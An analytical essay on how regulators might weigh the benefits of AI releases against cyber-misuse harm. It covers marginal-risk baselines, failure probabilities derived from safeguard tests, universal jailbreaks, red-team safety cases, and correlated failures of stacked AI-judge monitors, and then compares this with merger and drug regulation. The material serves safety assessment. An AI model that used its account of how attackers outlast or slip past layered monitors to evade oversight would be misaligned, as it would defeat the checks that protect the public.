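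The choice of baseline can change the estimate severalfold. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, compared with a world without AI, a model like Mythos Preview adds 67.9 billion dollars a year in harm. The figure is 55.9 billion for a model like OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and 49.9 billion for older models that never completed it. If GPT-5.5 is already public and attackers switch to the better model, Mythos Preview adds only 12 billion.

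Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 15 billion dollars to the harm from those already released. GPT-5.5 adds 6 billion and Mythos Preview adds 12 billion, so both pass. The total rises from 49.9 billion to 67.9 billion, and the next developer may add up to 15 billion more.

The main objection to comparing each model with its predecessors is that small increases in harm add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likens this to boiling a frog, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that it can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the total could grow exponentially. It would if the limit on each increase were a percentage, since ten releases that each add 20% would multiply the harm by about six. If the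 limit were in dollars, the total would grow linearly, which is slower but still has no end. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute amounts for a different reason, which is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

European transport regulators use a rule of this kind, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is added to the models already in use, and attackers can choose among them all.

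Competition makes the problem worse. GovAI notes that some companies use a rival's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that Google DeepMind's framework allows comparisons with competitors to justify a release. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly if they also took into account the systems they expect rivals to release.

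*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, argues that the concept of marginal risk has become a way to justify unacceptable risks. In an example from the discussion, three developers each have an independent 80% chance, presumably of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two, so each developer could truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points.

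Still, the official has to consider what is already available, because refusing a model that offers nothing beyond it prevents little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point, but cautions that a comparison on release day isn't enough for an open-weight model, because people can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

The right baseline depends on what the official controls. If the official cannot restrict a rival's model, that model will stay in use even if this application is refused, so the application should be compared with the world as it is. But when a regulator rules on every application, each approval changes the baseline for the next. That regulator needs to estimate both the harm each application would add to the current world and the total harm from AI relative to a fixed date before these systems existed. If the added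 harm is small but the total is too high, the regulator has a reason to refuse the application and restrict earlier models too.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether the baseline includes existing AI. An official should require each applicant to name the baseline and give its date.

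### Count the benefits the same way

Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as harms. Suppose a rival already sells a product much like Application B. If the regulator refuses B, the rival's product would still provide 250 million of the 400 million dollars in benefit, and criminals would still do 200 million of the 300 million in expected harm. Approving B therefore adds 150 million in benefit and 100 million in expected harm, for a net gain of 50 million. A developer who counts the full benefit but only the additional harm would report a net gain of 300 million.

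The formula for harm also works for benefits. Application B's benefit of 400 million dollars could come from 2 million users, each with a 40% chance of saving 500 dollars. Writing out the calculation lets the official check each number. The benefit is what users gain beyond the price they pay, plus what the company earns beyond its costs. The developer's revenue can't be used instead, because much of it is money moving from customers to the company.

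The official should also estimate the benefit separately for each release condition. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, limiting access to vetted customers removes more than 99% of the harm from public access. It might remove far less of the benefit if security teams gain most from the system, but nearly all of the benefit if ordinary people do. When defenders use the system to repair flaws, the official can count the repairs as a benefit or as a reduction in harm, but counting them as both would unfairly favor approval.

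Some gains and losses have no sensible price. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and great uncertainty, and handles effects on the public good badly. Leaving effects without a price out of the calculation gives them a value of zero. The official can instead list them beside the total and state whether they are large enough to change the decision. The official has to do this for both benefits and harms, or an applicant could describe vague benefits at length while counting only the harms that have a price.

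### False precision

A total of $67.9 billion looks more certain than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. US aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours partly because they have decades of experience with aircraft, but nobody has comparable records for AI.

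An official who refuses to write down a number is still making an estimate. Approving Application A because its benefit outweighs its risk means judging its expected harm to be below 400 million dollars. Writing the figure down lets other people dispute it. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which Jackson and colleagues find in many developers' thresholds, leave nothing definite to dispute. Some companies have been more specific. The developer Magic set one threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on important cyber tasks, then dropped it.

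Murray and colleagues add that people can learn from a numerical estimate because it can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and nothing unusual happens, the modelers have to review it. This works less well for smaller effects. An extra 67.9 billion dollars would raise the cost of cybercrime by about 14%, while estimates of the current cost differ by a factor of ten. Researchers could detect such a rise only by measuring the cost the same way every year, and even then they would struggle to show that one AI model had caused it.

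So the reply justifies writing the estimate down, but not relying on a single figure. An official should check whether the verdict changes anywhere within the whole range. For public access to a model like Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues give a range of 13.6 billion to 135.8 billion dollars to reflect uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime, and even the lowest figure is above 1 billion. For vetted customers, the range is 60 million to 630 million, which is entirely below 1 billion. But that second range depends on their assumption about how much misuse vetting prevents. If vetting let through 16 times as much misuse as they assumed, even the lowest figure would be close to 1 billion.

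## Turn test results into a failure probability

Once an official knows how much harm the system would do without its safeguard, they need the probability that the safeguard will fail. The two invented applications give this probability directly, as 10% for A and 60% for B. A real application would instead contain test results, such as that the filter stopped 900 of the testers' 1,000 harmful requests. An official who infers a 10% failure probability from that result could be far too optimistic.

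### Two meanings of "90% effective"

A developer could call a safeguard "90% effective" if it is leaky and stops nine harmful attempts in ten, or if it is all-or-nothing, with a 90% chance of stopping every attempt and a 10% chance of stopping none.

Suppose the 5 billion dollars of harm in Application A would come from 10,000 attacks a year, each costing 500,000 dollars. A leaky safeguard lets about 1,000 of them through, causing about 500 million dollars of harm. An all-or-nothing safeguard has a 90% chance of stopping every attack and a 10% chance of stopping none, so its expected harm is also 500 million dollars. An official who weighs expected harm against the benefit of 400 million dollars would refuse Application A with either safeguard, even though the actual harm in a given year could be very different.

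| | Leaky safeguard | All-or-nothing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $500 million | $500 million |
| Likely harm in a given year | $470 million to $530 million | Nothing (90% chance) or $5 billion (10% chance) |
| Successful attacks in the first month | About 83 | None, or about 833 |
| Ten such products with the same design | About $5 billion every year | Nothing (90% chance) or $50 billion (10% chance) |

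After the first month of use, the official would be almost certain whether the all-or-nothing safeguard works. If the official could then withdraw the system, a failure would cost about 417 million dollars instead of 5 billion, and the expected harm would fall from 500 million to about 42 million. This reduction is possible only if the harm shows up quickly and the system can be withdrawn. The official would learn little from a month with the leaky safeguard, because the harm would be about what they already expected.

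The last row of the table matters to a regulator who approves many products. If ten all-or-nothing safeguards fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails, but only a 1 in 10 billion chance that all ten do. If they share a design, one flaw can defeat all ten at once. The expected harm is $5 billion either way, so a regulator who looks only at expected harm will not notice the difference.

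Most real safeguards probably combine the two. They let a few attempts through on an ordinary day, and there is some chance that somebody will find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets almost any request past them. The failure probability then has two parts:

failure probability = chance of collapse + (1 − chance of collapse) × ordinary leak rate

With an 8% chance of collapse and a leak rate of 2%, the failure probability is about 9.8%. Tests done before anyone found the universal jailbreak would measure only the 2% leak rate, so the official would put the expected harm in Application A at 100 million dollars instead of 492 million. Anthropic's figure for its new Fable 5 filter has the same limitation because it covers only one known technique.

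### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the official didn't have the 10% for Application A and had to work from tests in which nobody got past the safeguard. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence if that chance is less than 5%.

For Application A, the failure rate to rule out is 8%, because 8% of 5 billion dollars is 400 million, the whole benefit. If the failure rate were 8%, the chance of 36 trials without a failure would be 0.92^36, or just under 5%. So 36 trials without a failure are enough to rule out 8%, but ruling out a lower rate takes many more.

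| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Expected harm in Application A at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | $400 million |
| 1% | 299 | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | $5 |

The 8% is an upper bound, and the true rate could be much lower. To calculate an average instead, the official must estimate how likely each failure rate was before the tests. Under a uniform prior, which is a common choice, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the average failure rate is then 1/(n + 2), which is 1/38 or 2.6% for 36 trials. The expected harm in Application A is then about 132 million dollars, compared with about 400 million at the upper bound.

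After a single failure, the two calculations can lead to different approval decisions. If one of the 36 attempts gets through, the average rises to 5.3% and the expected harm to 263 million dollars, so Application A still passes. But the upper bound rises to about 12.5%, or roughly 625 million dollars, and Application A fails. To bring the bound back below 8%, the developer would need 58 trials in total with no more than one failure.

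An official who compares expected harm with benefit should normally use the average, because expected harm is itself an average over everything that might be true. Using the upper bound adds a safety margin, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, and penalizes the developer for thin evidence. The margin shrinks with more testing. After 360 clean trials, the bound gives an expected harm of 41 million dollars and the average gives 14 million, and Application A passes easily on both. The average's main weakness is that it depends on the prior. An official whose past experience was equivalent to ten trials with one failure would get 2.2% rather than 2.6%. That difference is small, but with only a few trials the choice of prior could decide whether an application passes.

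Rare failures require so many trials that testing becomes difficult. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-trial formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

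That was the most favorable case, since it assumed no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before sale could not by itself establish how many people the cars would kill. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

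Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagreed and calculated that a few million miles would usually be enough to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes. Young, who works for a driving safety consultancy, used a different criterion, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Even by Young's calculation, validation in Sweden would take 1.9 billion miles because its roads are already so safe. An official therefore has to choose which failure rate to rule out before deciding whether a developer has tested enough.

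### Trials that resemble each other

Testers can send 30,000 requests to a language model far more cheaply than they can drive a car 275 million miles. But the formula only works if the trials are independent, and many of those requests may test the same thing. Suppose testers send 100 different requests 300 times each, and each request either always gets past the safeguard or never does. They have effectively run 100 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

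Rewording a harmful request can also change the chance of a harmful answer, even when the meaning stays the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports this effect in an experiment that used a language model to produce 25 rewrites of harmful requests. The result for one wording was a poor guide to the model's behavior, but estimates that covered many requests could accurately approximate the risk from requests outside the test.

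Some failures are so rare that they appear only after release, when a model may answer billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from smaller tests. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce the unwanted behavior, and found that the highest probability in the sample rose predictably as they added requests. They extended that trend to forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. A developer who tested 10,000 requests could therefore forecast failures for perhaps 10 million, still far fewer than a released model may answer.

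*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing approval on this kind of statistical test. A regulator would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, which Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not specify, and the range of inputs over which the system must meet that limit. The developer would then test the system, calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, and receive a certificate only if the bound is below the limit.

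Testers make small random changes to an input, such as adding glare or scratches to a camera image, and measure how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. If those measurements follow a bell curve, testers can use the curve to estimate the chance of an error, even if they never observe one. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl illustrated the plan with an automatic braking system and a limit borrowed from aviation, one failure in a billion hours, but reported no test results for it. Their method looks impractical for that limit, because their formula for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, would require more than 2 quintillion sampled inputs to bring the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence. The method would be more practical for a limit such as 1%, which would take about 23,000 inputs.

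A larger problem for the two applications here is that the certificate does not cover adversaries. Levy and Perl treat failures as random accidents, as aviation engineers do, and do not claim to measure malicious attacks. They also say that the certificate is void outside the tested range of inputs. The method is also less reliable for language models, because measurements from text with random typing errors often do not follow the bell curve. In one check the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, but the formal guarantee does not hold without the curve. The method could suit a braking system that faces bad weather, but it would reveal little about how well a filter withstands criminals who are trying to get around it.

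### People who try again

A person who is refused can try again. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries seven times has a 52% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries 22 times has a 90% chance. If the filter blocks 99% of attempts, someone who tries 69 times still has a 50% chance.

So a block rate per attempt can greatly overstate how much harm a safeguard prevents. If every attacker in Application A tries seven times and needs to succeed only once, the expected harm is about 2.6 billion dollars rather than 500 million. A rule that closes an account after three refusals would cut each account's chance of success to 27%, though attackers could open new accounts.

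Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops a request once may keep stopping it, so repeated attempts may succeed less often than the formula predicts. But people also learn from refusals and share what works, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) warns that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, so a two-week test by 20 people may miss jailbreaks that a million users would find in a year.

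Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, avoid this problem by measuring how long an attacker takes to get past the safeguards, instead of how many attempts the safeguards block. They describe how a hypothetical developer could turn those measurements into a yearly figure for harm.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
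2. A red team, meaning people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how long each member takes and how many requests succeed.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose when their accounts are closed, which a separate team measures.
4. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of causing harm rises with the time they spend.
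5. The developer calculates the additional harm per year with the safeguards in place.

In the fourth and fifth steps, the safeguard works by making people give up. Suppose an attack takes one month with an unprotected system, and 1,000 people are willing to spend at least that long on it. Of these, 400 would continue for two months and 100 would continue for four. If getting past the safeguards adds one month, 400 people succeed and the failure probability is 40%. If it adds three months, 100 succeed and the failure probability is 10%. A filter could block 99% of requests in both cases, so the block rate alone doesn't determine the failure probability.

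The argument depends on the red team being at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red team members to be paid large sums for breaking through the safeguards and to have no stake in the developer. They also assume each attack is independent, which stops being true when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. To allow for this, they simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, and they assume the developer would respond within one month.

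Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and it uses no real developer's figures. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it would not cover a skilled ransomware gang in Application A. They also say the approach is hard to justify if a few answers can cause serious harm. Still, it requires the right measurement, and developers could supply it. Anterola and colleagues want audited measurements of safeguards to replace the release multipliers in their cyber estimate.

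### Layers that fail together

Developers often stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would then miss 1% together, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

The gap widens with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together. The paper also compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concludes that many would fail under the same conditions. Its analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how large the overlap is.

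Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for safeguards on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. Some safeguards were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to block it. Another was a fixed set of rules that searched the text for dangerous patterns. Yang tested them on 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

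| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If these rates applied to Application A, an official who multiplied the two judges' separate failure rates would expect about 55 million dollars of harm. Using the measured rate at which both judges failed together gives about 260 million. The rules alone performed slightly worse than a judge, but pairing a judge with the rules worked much better than pairing it with a second judge, probably because rules and judges work so differently. Yang could not establish how much of the overlap in the judges' failures came from a shared weakness and how much from some actions being hard for any judge to recognize.

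A safeguard's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to what it adds to the other safeguards. When Yang added more rules to the rule layer, that layer missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the AI judges already caught nearly all of the actions the new rules caught, and in a stack with three judges the new rules caught nothing extra. Yang also found that five conclusions changed depending on whether sending an action to a human for review counted as catching it. Testers should settle such definitions before they see the results.

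Rules and a judge together did well in Yang's experiment, but they may do worse against a determined attacker. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards, and the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they had not been designed for. An attacker who knows how both layers work can look for an action that neither will catch.

An official should ask for tests in which people try to defeat the whole stack at once. If the developer has tested only the separate layers, the official can at least avoid assuming that they fail independently. If there is a 2% chance that a single method defeats every layer, the failure probability can't fall below 2%, however many layers the developer adds. In Application A, a 2% failure probability means 100 million dollars of expected harm.

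### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer may combine all this evidence and claim a failure probability of 0.1%, the figure that Clymer and colleagues gave in their 2024 report as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. But the figure is correct only if the developer's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include the possibility that it is not:

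failure probability = (chance the argument is sound × failure probability if it is) + (chance it is unsound × failure probability if it is unsound)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the safeguard would then have a 50% chance of failing. The overall probability of failure is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%, which raises the expected harm in Application A from $5 million to about $130 million. Almost all of the 2.6% comes from the possible flaw in the argument, so more tests of the same sort would barely reduce it. If they cut the claimed failure probability from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would still be about 2.5%.

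Ord and colleagues developed the formula for global catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could create a dangerous black hole. One physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the physics behind it.

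A 5% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of medicine about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

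To make the estimate less arbitrary, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For a safeguard, the theory might be that attackers give up when an attack takes too long. The model would include the test requests and the red team that stands in for real attackers. If the official is 98% confident in the theory, 98% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculations, the chance that all three are sound is about 95%.

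The model linking test results to a failure probability may be the hardest part to defend, because accurate tests can still provide little evidence for the claim that matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a Google DeepMind argument that an AI model was incapable of certain dangerous behavior. The tests only weakly supported the argument's stronger claims, such as that the AI model could not act as stealthily as the most skilled people.

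One objection is that an unsound argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that if the claimed probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. For Application B, whose failure probability is 60%, the same allowance for error (a 5% chance of a flaw and a 50% chance of failure if there is one) lowers the estimate slightly, to 59.5%.

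A stronger objection is that the 5% and the 50% are guesses. If there is only a 1% chance of a flaw in the argument, and a 10% chance of failure if there is one, the result is 0.2% instead of 2.6%. Officials can't use the formula to decide which guesses are right, but they can use it to work out how confident they must be in the argument to accept a claim that the chance of failure is 0.1%. The developer can then explain why that much confidence is justified.

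A second argument can reduce the doubt far more than extra trials would. Suppose another team reaches the same 0.1% by a different method, with an argument that also has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the failure probability falls from 2.6% to about 0.2%. But arguments can share flaws, just as filters can. If both teams used the same test requests, and those requests left out an important kind of attack, the second argument would do little to reduce the original 5%.

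## Compare expected harm with a standard of proof

Once officials have figures for the benefit, the harm and the failure probability, they can calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely the safeguard must be to work before approval is worthwhile. Application A's safeguard has a 90% chance of working, which is well over half but just short of its break-even probability of 92%. Application B's has a 40% chance, which is under half but twice its break-even probability of 20%. The two methods therefore gave opposite results for both applications.

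### The break-even probability

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Approval brings the benefit whether or not the safeguard works, and brings the harm only if it fails. So the expected value of approval is the benefit minus (1 − chance of working) × harm.
2. Refusal is worth nothing either way, so approval is better if the benefit exceeds (1 − chance of working) × harm.
3. Dividing both sides by the harm gives benefit ÷ harm > 1 − chance of working.
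4. Rearranging gives the rule:

approve if the chance of working > 1 − (benefit ÷ harm if the safeguard fails)

For Application A, 400 million divided by 5 billion is 8%, so the break-even probability is 92%. For Application B, 400 million divided by 500 million is 80%, so the break-even probability is 20%. If the benefit is larger than the harm, the break-even probability is below zero, and approval is worthwhile even if the safeguard is certain to fail.

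The formula also shows how much a small error in an estimate matters, because the expected value of approval equals the harm multiplied by the gap between the actual chance and the break-even chance. Application A is 2 percentage points short of the break-even chance, and 2% of 5 billion dollars is the expected loss of 100 million calculated earlier. Each percentage point is worth 50 million dollars in A but only 5 million in B. Raising A's chance of working from 90% to 93% would turn the expected loss of 100 million into an expected gain of 50 million. The estimate for B could be wrong by almost 20 points without changing the decision.

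The formula holds only if the benefit survives a failure. If a failure ended the benefit, for example because the regulator had to withdraw the system immediately, the break-even probability would be harm ÷ (harm + benefit). That is 92.6% for A, which is hardly different, but 55.6% for B, which would no longer pass. So before using the formula, an official has to ask what happens to a system's users if its safeguard fails.

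### The ratio built into a standard of proof

The same formula can be solved for the ratio of harm to benefit. If a regulator requires the same probability of safety from every applicant, that requirement is correct for exactly one ratio.

| Chance of working required | Ratio of harm to benefit that makes it correct | Harm at that ratio if the benefit is $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $800 million |
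| 80% | 5 | $2 billion |
| 90% | 10 | $4 billion |
| 95% | 20 | $8 billion |
| 99% | 100 | $40 billion |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $400 billion |

So a standard of proof is an expected-harm rule in which someone has already set the values of the harm and the benefit. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the harm is twice the benefit. At that ratio, a false approval loses as much as a false refusal gives up, so it makes sense to go with the likelier outcome. This standard suits a lawsuit over a debt, where a mistake costs either side the same sum, but not Application A, whose potential harm is 12.5 times its benefit, or Application B, where the ratio is only 1.25.

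No single percentage would work for both A and B, because the standard would have to be above 90% to refuse A and below 40% to approve B.

### When harm comes in degrees

Suppose a third system also brings a benefit of 400 million dollars, but has a 60% chance of doing no harm, a 30% chance of doing 300 million dollars of harm and a 10% chance of doing 3 billion. The expected harm is 390 million, so approval is just worthwhile. If the worst outcome were 6 billion instead, the expected harm would be 690 million and the official should refuse. The chance that the system does more good than harm is 90% in both versions, so an official who reports only whether the system is "safe" would give the same answer for both.

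The decision can also depend on how "safe" is defined. If "safe" means that the system does no harm, this system has a 60% chance of being safe. If it means that the system does more good than harm, the chance is 90%. Under an 80% standard, the first definition leads to refusal and the second to approval.

Spiegel (2025), in *The balance of probabilities vs. the balance of harms in merger control*, compares the methods for any distribution of outcomes. His model defines a merger's effect as consumers' welfare if it goes ahead minus their welfare if it does not. The authority doesn't know this effect, but it knows how likely each value is. If it blocks mergers that are more likely than not to be harmful, it blocks those whose median effect (the value with half the probability on either side) is negative. If it weighs harms by their probability, it blocks mergers whose mean effect is negative.

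The two AI applications fit this model. Application A has a median effect of plus 400 million but a mean of minus 100 million, because a rare disaster pulls the average down. Application B has a median of minus 100 million but a mean of plus 100 million, because it will most likely cause a small loss but could produce a much larger gain. A regulator who switches from the median to the mean therefore becomes stricter about applications with a long tail of bad outcomes and more lenient about those with a long tail of good ones.

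Spiegel argues that neither test uses more information than the other, since an official needs the whole distribution to find either number. That is a fair description of what the official has to work out. But the third system's median stays the same when its worst outcome doubles from 3 billion to 6 billion, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the verdict.

His numerical examples suggest that the choice of test often matters little. In one, two of six identical firms merge, and the authority doesn't know how far the merger will cut their costs. The saving is equally likely to be any value from 1 to some maximum, and the two tests disagree only if that maximum is between 4.703 and 4.714. In the other, the authority doesn't know how efficient the target firm would have become by itself, and the tests disagree only if the merger's cost saving is between 5.214 and 5.223. These ranges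 are tiny because the uncertainty is spread evenly and the effects on consumers change smoothly, which keeps the mean close to the median. In AI applications with a small chance of a very large loss, the mean can be far from the median, so the choice of test can matter more.

### The British argument over mergers

The UK has had the fullest public debate about replacing a standard of proof with a test of expected harm. By 2018 the five largest digital companies had made more than 400 acquisitions in ten years, and no authority had blocked any of them. Furman's panel thought the legal test was partly to blame. When Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, Instagram had some chance of growing into a serious rival, but an authority would have struggled to show that this was more likely than not. The panel proposed a "balance of harms" test to help the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) challenge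 such deals.

Spiegel lists academic supporters of the idea, including Michael Katz and Howard Shelanski, who argued for it in 2007, and Massimo Motta and Martin Peitz, who endorsed the panel's version in 2021. He also reports Luís Cabral's estimate that the change would raise welfare by 15%. Cabral got this figure from a calibrated model of start-ups, the large firms that buy them, and the authority that reviews the purchases. The gain could therefore be large under plausible assumptions, but no authority has tried the change and measured the result.

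The panel claimed that its test would only add to the mergers an authority could block. Spiegel disagrees, because weighing harms should also allow mergers that fail the old test but have a small chance of a very large benefit. They disagree partly because the panel would have presumed that any merger that failed the old test was harmful, so none could be approved under the new one. An AI regulator who copied this design would refuse Application A because of its expected harm and Application B because its safeguard will probably fail. Refusing B would forgo an expected gain of 100 million dollars, whereas a regulator who actually weighed the harms would approve it.

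The CMA itself opposed the plan. In *Digital Competition Expert Panel recommendations*, its chief executive, Coscelli (2019), conceded that earlier decisions, including the one on Instagram, had not fully considered important evidence. But he thought existing law was flexible enough to correct this. He worried about unintended consequences and expected the test to make more mergers suspect than the panel seemed to think.

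Practitioners objected that estimates of both harms and benefits would be unreliable. Frontier Economics said that a merger's benefits are arguably even harder to measure than its harms, especially when the benefits are better management or new ideas. Authorities therefore rarely clear a merger because of its benefits, and when they do, they tend to rely on measurable cost savings. An authority that quantifies speculative harms but demands hard evidence of benefits will block too many mergers. The same problem applies to AI, where a developer's claims about future medical discoveries are as difficult to verify as a critic's claims about future attacks.

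The later plan for the most powerful digital firms kept the yes-or-no question but lowered the standard to a "realistic prospect". Oxera, in a report that Amazon commissioned, argued that this would stop good deals. It concluded that the lower standard would probably have prevented two deals that the CMA had cleared after full investigations, PayPal's purchase of iZettle and Amazon's investment in Deliveroo. Amazon had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Oxera is right that a lower standard can stop good deals. It replaces one built-in ratio with another, and it blocks deals over unlikely small harms as well as unlikely large ones.

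Oxera also argued that uncertainty calls for stricter rather than weaker proof. The break-even formula does not support this as a general rule, because the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be, and uncertainty about whether a harm will happen doesn't change that.

Neither proposal has changed the ordinary test. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026), dated September 3, apply the "realistic prospect" standard in a short first investigation, which decides whether a merger needs a closer look. In the second phase, the CMA must find that a substantial loss of competition is more likely than not. The same standard of evidence applies to every kind of harm, including the loss of a future rival, and the CMA does not normally quantify the harm. It may consider a market's size or importance when deciding whether a loss is "substantial", but a 10% chance of an enormous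 loss still fails the more-likely-than-not test.

A carefully worded standard of proof can provide some of the benefit of both methods. Spiegel cites Steven Salop's argument that American agencies have an easier task than usually described, because they need only show it is more likely than not that a merger *may* lessen competition substantially. The standard then applies to the existence of a risk rather than to the harm itself. An AI official could similarly ask whether Application A's expected harm more likely than not exceeds its benefit. On the figures given, it does, so the official could refuse A even though its safeguard will probably work.

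### A different standard for each disease

Drug regulators have to balance the same two mistakes. In a typical trial, half the patients take the drug and half take a placebo or an existing treatment, and the regulator checks whether the difference between the groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The significance level, usually 2.5%, is the share of useless drugs that would pass such a test by luck. Lowering it keeps out more useless drugs, but it also keeps out more drugs that work unless the trial gets bigger.

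Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the level should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Their method has the same structure as the break-even formula:

1. Put a cost on approving a useless drug, which they assume has side effects, and a cost on rejecting one that works. The costs are losses of health, which they based on national data about the burden of each disease.
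2. Assign a probability, before the trial, that the drug works.
3. Work out the expected cost of every combination of trial size and pass mark, counting the patients in the trial as well as future patients.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest expected cost.

| Disease | Best significance level |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
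| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

A significance level of 27.9% would let through more than a quarter of useless drugs, but only about 1% of patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer survived for five years, so a useless drug would harm them much less than missing one that worked. The usual 2.5% is too strict for these patients and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, which support the same conclusion. They are 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

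The calculation also works in reverse. If we assume that 2.5% is the best level, we can infer how the regulator must be weighing the two mistakes. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* applies a simpler version to two conventions in medical research, a 5% limit on false positives (2.5% in each direction) and a 20% limit on missed effects. Together they imply that a false positive is four times as serious as a missed effect, a ratio that probably few people who use the conventions have ever chosen. If an AI regulator weighed false approvals and false refusals in the same ratio, the harm would be five times the benefit and the break-even probability would be 80%.

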